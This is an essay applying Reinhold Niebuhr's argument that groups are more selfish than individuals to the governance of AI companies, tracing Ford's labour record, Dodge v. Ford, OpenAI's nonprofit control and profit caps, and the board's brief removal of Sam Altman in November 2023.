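# Nonprofit, capped-profit and public-benefit structures as checks on corporate egoism

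## Niebuhr on group selfishness, and the company law needed to test him

Several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have adopted unusual legal structures with the stated aim of keeping profit from overriding a public purpose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the charity's control and capped investors' returns. Since October 2025 a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also a PBC, and it gave the right to elect most of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Outside AI, charitable foundations have controlled large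 Danish businesses for generations.

Each of these structures rests on the belief that founders can arrange a company so that it keeps to its purpose even when doing so costs money. Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971), an American Protestant theologian, gave some of the best-known reasons for doubting this. He led the Christian realist school, which holds that self-interest and the will to power are permanent and that any just order must reckon with them. Niebuhr argued that groups are more selfish than the people in them, and that power held by others restrains groups far more reliably than their own good intentions do. He was thinking mainly of nations, classes and races, but he reached this view partly by watching the Ford Motor Company from the Detroit parish he served from 1915 to 1928.

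### Why groups behave worse than their members

Niebuhr set out the thesis in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932). He aimed the book at his own allies, the liberal Protestants and secular reformers who expected education, science and goodwill to bring about a just society. In the introduction he calls for a sharp distinction between the moral behaviour of individuals and that of social groups, "national, racial, and economic", but concedes that the title puts this "too unqualifiedly". More than thirty years later, in *Man's Nature and His Communities* (1965), he passed on a friend's suggestion that a better title would have been "The Not So Moral Man in His Less Moral Communities". The thesis therefore requires only that groups be less moral than individuals, even if individuals are not good.

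Niebuhr starts with what restrains an individual. People have some natural sympathy for those they live among, and reason lets them see their own claims from outside and feel embarrassed to demand for themselves what they refuse to others. In a student essay, *Reinhold Niebuhr's Ethical Dualism* (King Institute), Martin Luther King Jr. singled out the key passage: individuals can sometimes prefer another's advantage to their own, but groups find this much harder because they have "less reason to guide and to check impulse" and less capacity to see past themselves.

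Niebuhr had several explanations for the difference. A group has no single mind that can stand back and examine itself. A few members may see further than the rest, but they have to win over the others, who are held together mostly by habit, emotion and common interest. Sympathy also works best face to face, and the members of a nation or an industry usually don't see the people it harms. Niebuhr had already written in his Detroit diary, *Leaves from the Notebook of a Tamed Cynic* (1929), that people treat each other less decently in large organisations and nations than at close range. The selfish impulses of individuals also add up, and grow stronger when they share an outlet.

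Niebuhr's least obvious explanation for group selfishness is that the loyalty of a group's members can increase it. A patriot who gives up time, money or life for the nation is truly unselfish, but the nation can use that devotion for purely selfish ends. The same could happen in a company whose staff work long hours for a mission they believe in. Their sincerity would make the company stronger but would not by itself make it less selfish.

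Niebuhr thought that people use reason to check their self-interest, but very often also to justify it in moral terms. Privileged classes persuade themselves that their privileges serve everyone, and nations describe their wars as the defence of civilisation. Groups do this partly to persuade outsiders and partly to keep the support of their own members, who have consciences and would give less to a cause they saw as plain greed. Little (1993), in a reassessment of the book, applies the point to diplomacy, arguing that moral language without self-criticism distracts from the real motives of the statesmen who use it.

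Niebuhr generally suspected self-deception where others suspected lying. In a 1927 diary entry he describes an unnamed businessman who added six million dollars of stock to his company's books, at least five million of which would go to him. The added stock let the company claim low returns whenever workers asked for more. Meanwhile the man gave fifty or a hundred thousand dollars at a time to grateful religious organisations. Niebuhr could not decide whether the man was a hypocrite or honestly believed himself a Christian. Philanthropy leaves the giver's power intact, and in *Moral Man* Niebuhr concluded that the powerful are more willing to be generous than to grant justice because generosity mixes real pity with a display of power.

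If groups reason poorly about their own claims, and mostly in support of them, then argument alone will rarely move a group that profits from an injustice. Niebuhr concluded that someone has to raise power against it. Law & Liberty's *Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist* quotes him calling the selfishness of human communities inevitable. He goes on to say that where it grows excessive, only competing interests can check it, and only if they add coercion to moral and rational persuasion. He never thought persuasion worthless, and he counted strikes, boycotts, votes and laws as coercion, as well as violence. Fox notes that he thought nonviolent coercion the right strategy for Black Americans. For Niebuhr, the highest ideal for an individual is unselfishness, but for a society it is justice, which one can demand of a group without first making it kind.

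Niebuhr supports his argument with historical illustrations but no measurements, and it is hard to refute because a reader can explain any decent act by a group as long-run prudence. The argument also applies only partly to companies. Unlike a nation, a company is subject to the laws of a higher authority, and its employees can leave. Niebuhr noticed that size made a difference. In a diary entry reprinted in *Reinhold Niebuhr on Christianity in Detroit*, he observes that modern industry treats untrained men over fifty as "junk", but says he could name quite a few smaller firms where the owner took a personal interest in his men and treated them better.

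### What Niebuhr thought institutions could do

Niebuhr still thought institutional design was worthwhile, even in Detroit. In a 1925 diary entry he rejected the pessimist's view that only reorganising society does any good and that reforming people does none. He wanted to do both, and he thought social systems should be arranged so that they "not aggravate but mitigate" people's native tendency to expand at others' expense.

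He worked this out in *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, whose second volume (1943) contains his fullest account of how communities achieve some measure of justice. He argued that every community needs a central organising power, ordinarily a government, that can settle disputes more impartially than the disputants could and compel those who refuse to settle. It also needs a rough balance of power among its members, because the weak seldom get justice from the strong as a favour. The central power can turn into tyranny, since the people who run it have interests of their own, and the balance can turn into anarchy, since rivals who merely hold each other off are always close to open conflict. He thought no amount of moral progress would let a society do without either one. He judged both by the standard of love, and Religion Online's *Love and Justice*, a chapter by Bob Patterson, stresses that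 Niebuhr's social ethics grew out of that standard even as he insisted on recognising the struggle for power.

*The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944) uses the same view to defend democracy. The children of darkness are cynics who recognise no law above their own will. The children of light rightly believe that self-interest should submit to a wider law, but they foolishly underestimate how strong it is, even in themselves. Niebuhr wanted them to learn what the cynics know without becoming cynics, so that they could "beguile, deflect, harness and restrain" self-interest for the community's sake. A corporate charter could attempt any of these four things. The Library of America's *Reinhold Niebuhr* quotes the book's most famous line, that people's capacity for justice makes democracy possible and their "inclination to injustice makes democracy necessary". The second half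 applies to those who check others as much as to those being checked.

In *The Irony of American History* (1952), Niebuhr made a criticism of Marxists that bears directly on company structures. He said they assumed that economic power lies only in ownership and overlooked the power of the people who manage property. By then he had given up the socialism of his Detroit and early New York years. Time's *Theology: Taking Inventory*, a review of his 1965 book, reports that he still refused to let realism about human nature become a defence of unjust privilege.

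### Henry Ford's reputation and his payroll

Few employers have had a stronger claim to benevolence than Henry Ford. On January 5, 1914, he announced a minimum wage of five dollars a day, when, as Time later recalled, two dollars was good pay. Admirers called him an "inspired millionaire", while others called him a shrewd operator or a dangerous socialist. Teaching American History's introduction to *Henry Ford's Five-Day Week* (1922) reports that Ford said the raise made business sense, and that he also cut the working day to eight hours when ten or more was normal. Churchmen took him seriously. Jerome Davis gave Ford a chapter on "social blueprints" in an edited volume on business and the church. Samuel Marquis, Ford's former pastor and former head of the plant's welfare department, wrote a more sceptical book that, according to Time's *History's Bitterest Revenge*, left Ford's halo "very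 big if somewhat tin".

In 1926 Ford announced a five-day week. Niebuhr responded with "How Philanthropic Is Henry Ford?" in the *Christian Century*, a Protestant magazine. *The Niebuhr connection*, by the magazine's editor Buchanan (2009), recounts that he had written for it since 1922. Fox explains that Niebuhr had access to unpublished wage data from Ford's plants because he chaired the Detroit mayor's interracial committee. He criticized Ford over pay, the speed of work and, increasingly, what happened to workers when there was no work.

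Ford had said that wages would not fall, and newspapers as far away as New Zealand repeated that the shorter week came "without reduction of wages" (Papers Past). Niebuhr calculated that the average Ford worker had lost between $200 and $300 over the previous year. This is plausible, since Ford's minimum was by then six dollars a day, and losing one day a week for fifty weeks comes to $300. American newspapers also doubted Ford's claim. *Another Ford Fallacy*, an editorial in the Utah Digital Newspapers archive, reported that the plants had already been running five days a week for about six months, out of necessity, and that only a small percentage of the men had received raises, which were slight. *How Much Speed?*, from the same archive, pointed out that Ford did not intend to pay six days' wages for five days' work unless production rose. Niebuhr's readers could not check his unpublished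 data, but he seems to have been right that workers lost pay.

According to Fox, the company made as many cars in five days in 1925 as it had in six the year before, a fifth more each day. Better machinery or extra men could explain some of that increase, so it does not prove that every man worked a fifth harder. Still, The Spectator (1926) reported a similar concern from a *Daily Telegraph* correspondent, that with piece rates unchanged the men would have to work harder to earn the same money. The Spectator itself argued that the men would benefit overall, because a free Saturday would improve their health and was worth the extra effort. Niebuhr's polemic tends to leave out this side of the argument.

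The most serious charge concerns unemployment. Ford stopped making the Model T in May 1927 and did not sell its successor until December. Niebuhr published "Ford's Five-Day Week Shrinks" that June, and when the new car appeared, he compared the workers' losses with Ford's finances in his diary. Ford had told reporters that the car cost about $100 million to develop and that $250 million remained in the bank. Niebuhr estimated that Ford workers had lost $50 million or more in wages during the year. He did not show how he reached that figure, and he admitted that nobody knew how many families had lost their homes or taken children out of school. But if his estimate is roughly right, the company could have replaced all the lost wages with about a fifth of its cash. It made no provision for them, and Niebuhr complained that no one even asked whether it should.

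Looking back in 1965, Niebuhr called the five-dollar day a sham because, he said, most of the men worked only sporadically and had no insurance against unemployment, illness or old age. That seems too harsh. On the days they worked, the men did earn five dollars, far more than other employers paid. But Ford's reputation concealed the difference between a good daily wage and a secure yearly income, and Ford alone decided how large that difference was.

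According to Fox, the episode changed Niebuhr's mind about method as well as about Ford. He had spent years appealing to public opinion on labour's behalf, and he now saw those appeals as the rhetoric of someone without power. Detroit's car plants had almost no unions. Niebuhr wrote in 1926 that an industrial overlord will not share power with his workers "until he is forced to do so by tremendous pressure".

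### The company law behind the structures

Ford had faced such pressure once, from his own investors. In 1916 he stopped paying the company's usual large special dividends, saying that he preferred to expand, cut the price of cars and employ more men. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the stock and were building a rival car business, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919) the Michigan Supreme Court let the expansion go ahead but ordered the company to pay out about $19 million, reasoning that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. The investors had checked Ford, but for their own benefit and against a purpose that he presented as philanthropic. Ford then removed that check by buying out the Dodges and all the other outside holders. When Niebuhr examined the payroll seven years later, nobody outside the Ford family had a vote in the company.

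The case depends on a few concepts that recur whenever a company tries to bind itself. The law described below is that of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate.

Stockholders own a company's shares, each of which ordinarily carries a claim on profits and a vote. They elect the directors and vote on a few major matters, such as mergers, but do not run the business. The directors, acting together as the board, hold legal authority over the company. They appoint and can dismiss the officers, including the chief executive, who manage it from day to day. On paper, power runs from stockholders to directors to officers, but the officers know the most about what is going on. Directors know largely what officers tell them, and stockholders know less still. Niebuhr's remark about the power of managers fits this arrangement well.

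The charter is the document that founders file with the state to create the company. It can contain unusual rules, such as one that lets a particular body elect some of the directors. To amend it, the board normally proposes a change and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. A charter can require more than this, such as a two-thirds vote or the consent of a particular group of holders. But someone can nearly always change it, so it matters who can and what they would gain.

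Charters can also divide stock into classes with different rights, separating votes from claims on profits. In the mid-1930s, the Ford family split its company's stock into a large class without votes and a small class with all of them. Over the following years it gave or left most of the large class to a new charity, the Ford Foundation. By the early 1950s the foundation owned most of the company by value but had no say in running it. Other founders have given a charity or a trust votes with little or no claim on profits. People who value profit more than the founders did can buy ordinary voting shares and press for change, which is one cause of the slide toward profit called amoral drift.

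Directors of an ordinary company owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty, to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest ahead of their own. Courts seldom second-guess a board that acted in good faith, with reasonable information and without a personal stake, so directors can raise wages or delay a risky product if they can connect the decision to the company's long-run value. They have much less room to say openly that they are sacrificing stockholders' interests for some other good. Stockholders can sue to enforce these duties, but a worker or member of the public whom the company harms cannot.

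A charity has no stockholders. It may earn money and pay salaries, but nobody can take its surplus as an owner would, and its assets must keep serving its charitable purpose. Its directors owe their duties to that purpose. In many charities the sitting directors choose their own successors, so outsiders cannot vote them out. The main outside enforcer is the state attorney general, who has many other duties. A charity may own shares in a profit-making company and may control it, an arrangement called nonprofit control. This arrangement removes the pressure for profit that owners put on the board at the top of an ordinary company, but it also removes the people with the strongest motive to watch that board.

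### Five questions to put to a check

Christian realists have approached AI mostly as a matter of war and statecraft. *Christian Realism and Black Boxes of AI-Enabled Warfare* (Phillips, 2026) compares opaque AI systems to the Urim and Thummim, the biblical oracles whose answers came from a source no one could know. You On AI's *Reinhold Niebuhr*, a book-length web text, applies Niebuhr's ideas to AI more generally. Applying them to the ownership and control of AI companies, as this report does, appears to be new, since no published Christian realist study of that subject has turned up.

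Some people inside AI companies accept part of Niebuhr's premise. In May 2026 Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside Pope Leo XIV at the release of an encyclical on AI. Olah said that AI companies work under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", as Wagman (2026) reports in *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk". Niebuhr would probably have welcomed this candour and asked what power anyone had to act on it.

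The five questions below apply Niebuhr's texts to corporate structures, a subject he did not write about. Someone who reads him differently might choose other questions.

1. Does the check have power of its own? This comes straight from *Moral Man*. A body that can only advise or protest is in the position Niebuhr was in before 1926. Power of its own also means power that the company cannot easily buy back or vote away, as Ford bought back the Dodges' shares.

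2. Is it independent of the group it checks? Niebuhr thought that people who share in a privilege come to share its blind spots, usually in good faith. Money is the plainest tie. When Ford's officials wanted Detroit's clergy to stop helping the unions, Fox writes, they went to wealthy laymen and suggested frank talks with their pastors. Niebuhr was not exempt. He put off breaking with the liberal Protestants who paid for much of his speaking, and he wrote *Moral Man* only once his seminary post was secure.

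3. Does it learn what it needs to know in time? Niebuhr could challenge Ford's account of the five-day week because a seat on a city committee happened to give him the wage figures. Even so, they described a year that was already over, and the workers had already lost the money.

4. To whom does the check itself answer? Niebuhr expected any central power to drift toward tyranny if nothing balanced it, and he made no exception for the well-meaning. In his diary he criticised the churches for being less eager than democratic states to "circumscribe the authority and socialize the power of the leader". He joked that Methodist bishops endured parliamentary impotence once every four years and kept their authority for the rest of the time. A trust or a charity board that chooses its own members invites the same complaint.

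5. Has anyone used the check when using it was costly? In 1926 several ministers won praise for "courage" because they had let labour leaders speak from their pulpits. Niebuhr was unimpressed, since the speakers largely agreed with the ministers and said what they had been saying for years. A power that its holders have used only when nothing was at stake may still be real, but its record gives little reason to rely on it.

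## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its cap on investors' profit

OpenAI's founders began with a distrust of corporate motives similar to Niebuhr's. In 2015 Google owned DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory. That May, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in an email that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it got "startup-like compensation if it works". His plan therefore relied on financial ambition to recruit staff from the start, even with a nonprofit in charge. The email later became a court exhibit, and Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and others, reprints it.

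Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a charity that December. In the founding announcement, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*, they promised to advance AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They reasoned that researchers who owed nobody a profit could concentrate on doing good. An early version of OpenAI's website described its staff of 60 as dedicated to the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain". Niebuhr would have put little weight on that promise because it depended on the character of the people making it. The charity's legal form was a firmer safeguard, since the attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue if its directors misused its assets.

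In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter setting out how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but this duty was legally loose because humanity cannot sue to enforce it. OpenAI also said it expected to need substantial resources and would try to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

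The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Keeping this promise could mean giving up everything OpenAI had built, but OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough and shared its values, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI could also change the wording. Index.vn reported that when OpenAI issued new principles in 2026, it replaced many of its own commitments with suggestions for the whole industry.

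### Why the charity took investors

OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI says only about $130 million arrived, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The most capable AI systems also needed ever more computing power. In September 2017 Musk told Altman and Brockman that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to continuing with it as a nonprofit, and in February 2018 he left the board. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested soon afterwards, gave Fortune (2026) a less flattering account, saying Musk balked at paying what he had pledged and insisted on control.

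Musk later sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for private gain. The evidence suggests the founders had mixed motives. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an online digest of the court filings, quotes private notes from late 2017 in which Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about Altman's commercial plans. He could not imagine they had funded an open research effort so that its leaders could build a "closed, for profit thing" on top of it.

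OpenAI did need the money. By early 2023 Microsoft alone had invested about $13 billion, roughly a hundred times what donors had given. Altman testified in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise what OpenAI needed, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That is probably true of an organisation that meant to build the most advanced systems itself, but it is harder to settle whether OpenAI had to build them. The Charter allowed OpenAI to fulfil its mission by helping others reach AGI safely, but it also held that nobody could influence the outcome without being at "the cutting edge". If the second claim is right, it is hard to see how a charity could have managed on donations.

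### Who controlled what

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced *OpenAI LP*, which it called a "capped-profit" company. LP stands for limited partnership, a business run by a general partner, in which limited partners put in money or work, share the profits and have little say in management. Delaware law lets the partners write most of their own rules, including whose interests the managers must serve, and OpenAI relied heavily on this freedom.

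Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, trace legal authority at every level of OpenAI to the board of the original charity, OpenAI, Inc. The charity owned and controlled a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which ran OpenAI LP as its general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners. Microsoft came to hold its stake one level below the partnership, in a subsidiary that OpenAI GP LLC also managed.

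Investors had no vote on management and no seat on the board, however much they invested, so amoral drift could not come about in the usual way, through investors' control of the company. It also meant that nobody outside the board could replace its members. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the directors could add or remove directors, and The Economist described the board as answerable only to itself. The attorneys general could still intervene, but Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warn that regulators' depleted budgets would make that hard.

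OpenAI also restricted its directors' financial interests. Only a minority of them could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time, and those who did could not vote where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including on every decision about payouts. These were serious precautions, but they covered only financial stakes in the partnership. In March 2019 the board consisted of three employees (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and five outsiders. One of the outsiders, Reid Hoffman, was already a director of Microsoft, which invested that July, and his charitable foundation was among OpenAI's first investors. Hoffman may well have complied with the rules, since a charity's investment does not enrich its founder and a seat on Microsoft's board is not a stake in the partnership, but his position still gave him reasons to see matters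 as an investor would.

### What investors agreed to

Everyone who invested in OpenAI LP or worked for it signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money as a result. OpenAI put this in large purple boxes at the front of the paperwork. The operating agreement for the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested stated that the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could reinvest all its cash instead of paying anyone. It advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quote this wording from the agreement, and heise online's *Investments are donations* reports that it also appeared on OpenAI's website.

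Terms like these let OpenAI's managers justify a costly delay by pointing to a signed contract that put the mission first, without having to show that the delay would benefit investors in the long run. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, Jill Horwitz said the arrangement was "very carefully structured" to protect the charity's ultimate control, and Rose Chan Loui agreed that the operating agreements ranked the charity's purpose above profit.

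Despite the warning, investors kept a claim to a multiple of their money, which a donor would not have. They seem to have taken the risk more seriously than the idea that they were making a donation. Khosla sent his fund's own investors a letter of apology for a deal he knew looked "foolhardy". In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent his board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on $13 billion, as GeekWire reported from the trial.

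The duty to put the mission first was also contractual. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain points out that OpenAI created this duty through the operating agreement, and that the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. OpenAI had also allowed for change in 2019, when it wrote that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" but might "update our implementation as the world changes". The Charter and the mission would stay, but the board could change how they were enforced.

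The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings and found that in 2020 it still described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a year after it had promised investors up to a hundred times their money. The phrase was defensible on a narrow reading, because the charity itself owed investors nothing, but it no longer described the business the charity controlled.

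### Microsoft's licence and the exception for AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. It received the right to sell products based on OpenAI's technology and, for some years, to be OpenAI's only cloud computing supplier. The licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when a system counted as AGI. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

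On paper, the power to declare that OpenAI had built AGI was the strongest the board held. It could have denied Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, the most valuable thing OpenAI might ever make. But using it would have been very risky. The definition of AGI left room for argument, since people can disagree about which work counts as economically valuable and how much of it is "most". Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and so had reason to contest the decision, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers. The board never made the declaration while the original terms lasted, but it may simply not have thought OpenAI had built AGI. The record therefore does not show what the board would have done if it had thought so.

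### The arithmetic of the cap

The cap limited each investor's total payout but did not reduce returns below that limit. In the first round, the limit was 100 times the investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the charity.

OpenAI negotiated the profit cap separately with each investor and said in 2019 that it expected the caps to fall in later rounds. Evidence from the trial suggests that they did. The Next Web reported the University of Michigan's terms, and Ithildin gives Microsoft's, which add up to the $92 billion in Smith's memo.

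| Investor | Invested | Ceiling on payout | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, early round | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |

These figures also fit Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was in "single digits now", quoted in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

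The hundredfold cap would not have limited Khosla's return until OpenAI was worth about $100 billion. Khosla invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which bought about 5% of the company. A hundredfold return would be $5 billion, the value of a 5% stake in a $100 billion company. Later investors would have diluted that stake. If dilution had halved it, OpenAI would have needed to reach about $200 billion before the cap made a difference.

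In 2019 those numbers looked fanciful, and TechCrunch reported worries that the structure was "limited" in name only. At trial, Musk testified that capped profits would not break the founders' agreement. When a lawyer pressed him, he said that it depended on the cap, and that with a "super high" one OpenAI was "really a for-profit" (Fortune, 2026). The court never ruled on that point. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims.

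The limit on investors' profit proved less remote than critics had claimed in 2019. Investors valued OpenAI at $80 billion to $90 billion around the end of 2023 and at $300 billion by April 2025. At that valuation, a first-round investor could have lost two-thirds of the original share to dilution and still reached the ceiling on paper. However, the cap applied only to money that investors actually received, and OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. No investor is reported to have drawn enough cash to reach a ceiling before OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, so the charity apparently never received any money from them.

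Ithildin, citing the judge's January 2026 order, puts the structure's combined ceiling "north of $250 billion", with the charity entitled to the rest. Microsoft's $92 billion and a $150 billion cap for the employees' holding company account for almost all of the ceiling. OpenAI said in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues on similar grounds that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lay above the caps. On this view, the cap was meant to keep a few investors from owning the proceeds of AGI, and was never meant to affect an ordinary success.

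### A ceiling that rises by a fifth each year

In November 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025. According to the forum post on the cap, OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the change. The trial largely confirmed the report. A footnote in Smith's memo described the same increase, which, according to Ithildin's digest, applied to Microsoft's $60 billion ceiling from 2023. It is unclear whether the first investors' ceilings also rose.

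Growth of 20% a year doubles a ceiling in about four years and multiplies it by 6.2 in ten, so Microsoft's $60 billion would have become about $124 billion after four increases and $372 billion after ten. Those figures understate the effect on the charity, because the investor's stake has to reach a ceiling that keeps rising. If a company's value rises by half each year, a stake that must grow sixfold to reach its initial ceiling gets there in about four and a half years if the ceiling is fixed, but needs eight if the ceiling rises by 20% a year. If the company grows by 20% a year or less, the stake never reaches the rising ceiling.

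A defender could answer that the increase worked like interest, because OpenAI could reinvest its profits for years without paying anyone, and a fixed sum loses value the longer one waits for it. That is a fair reason for some increase, but 20% is a high rate for a claim that already stood at six times the investment.

### Whom the cap restrained

The best case for the cap is that investors needed the chance of a large return to justify the risk. An investment with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success must return a hundred times the money to break even on average. With a return of six times, the chance needed is one in six. Judged by what people knew at the time, the falling multiples look like a reasonable attempt to pay for risk and no more. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified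 that the investment worked out "because we took the risk" and that the return could just as easily have been zero. He added, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*, that a bigger pie benefited the charity too.

The cap was much weaker as a restraint on conduct. An investor below the ceiling gains from each extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary stockholder does, and has the same reason to favour a quick launch or a smaller safety budget. OpenAI's investors remained below their ceilings while it grew from a laboratory of about 100 people into a large business. The cap also did not limit what managers get from running a powerful company, such as influence and fame. Only the charity's control over the business could slow OpenAI down when safety required it.

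While OpenAI was small, investors lost nothing by accepting a cap they did not expect to reach. As the company became more valuable, they had more to gain from removing the cap, and OpenAI needed more new money from people who could make its removal a condition of investing. Investors could not remove it alone, so critics who say that the people bound by the cap could revise it are only partly right. The charity was entitled to all profit above the cap, so its board had to agree to give that up, and the attorneys general could object. But the board was also responsible for a company that needed more money from investors, and the public, for whose benefit the charity held its claim, had no vote.

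Both protections thus depended on a few directors being willing to refuse money and able to enforce the refusal. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz write that unless the directors fulfil their duties, even the most carefully designed structure is "for naught". In 2019 the charity moved almost all its employees and intellectual property into the business it was supposed to govern, and Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employee at the charity before March 2026. He may not have known everything, but a charity without staff could do little to check what the executives told its board. By November 2023 the board had six members, three of them OpenAI executives. That month it dismissed Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days.

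## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

Three of the six directors were OpenAI executives: Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. None of these three held equity in OpenAI. Three more directors, including Reid Hoffman, had left earlier that year, and nobody had replaced them.

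The bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any one of them by written consent, without warning or a meeting, and the board could also dismiss the chief executive. A majority of the six directors was four, and Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote against Altman, so the other four all had to agree. In October 2025, Sutskever testified for Musk's lawsuit that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until the departures left a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The quotation is from *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial copy of the testimony posted online.

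### From Friday to Tuesday

At about noon on Friday, November 17, the four directors told Altman on a video call that they had dismissed him. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. In a public statement (OpenAI, 2023), they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

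Microsoft's executives learned of the decision about a minute before the public. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, Satya Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and on Sunday he went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace him, was also working to bring him back.

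The directors refused and on Sunday night replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Dozens of employees announced they were quitting. Shear also threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary published soon afterwards.

By Monday morning Nadella had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees then sent the board a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman. The employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and warned that they might leave for Microsoft (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). They added that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone (SBS, *OpenAI is in crisis*). About 500 people signed at first, and more than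 700 had signed by the afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97% (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023).

Sutskever was one of the signatories, and he publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. His change of side made no legal difference because Altman and Brockman were off the board. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had three of the four votes, and they held out for one more day.

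Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached a settlement. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a new board with D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The old board did win some concessions: neither Altman nor Brockman got his seat back, Altman accepted an investigation by outside lawyers, and D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed him, remained. But Altman rejoined the board less than four months later.

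### What came out afterwards

During the five days, outsiders knew little about the board's reasons beyond the phrase about candour. An internal memo added that the directors were not accusing Altman of malfeasance. Many people guessed that the cause was a dispute over commercial products or a secret research breakthrough.

In March 2024 OpenAI announced the result of the investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, since a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to. OpenAI released a summary but no written report, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Altman then rejoined the board, which also gained three new directors.

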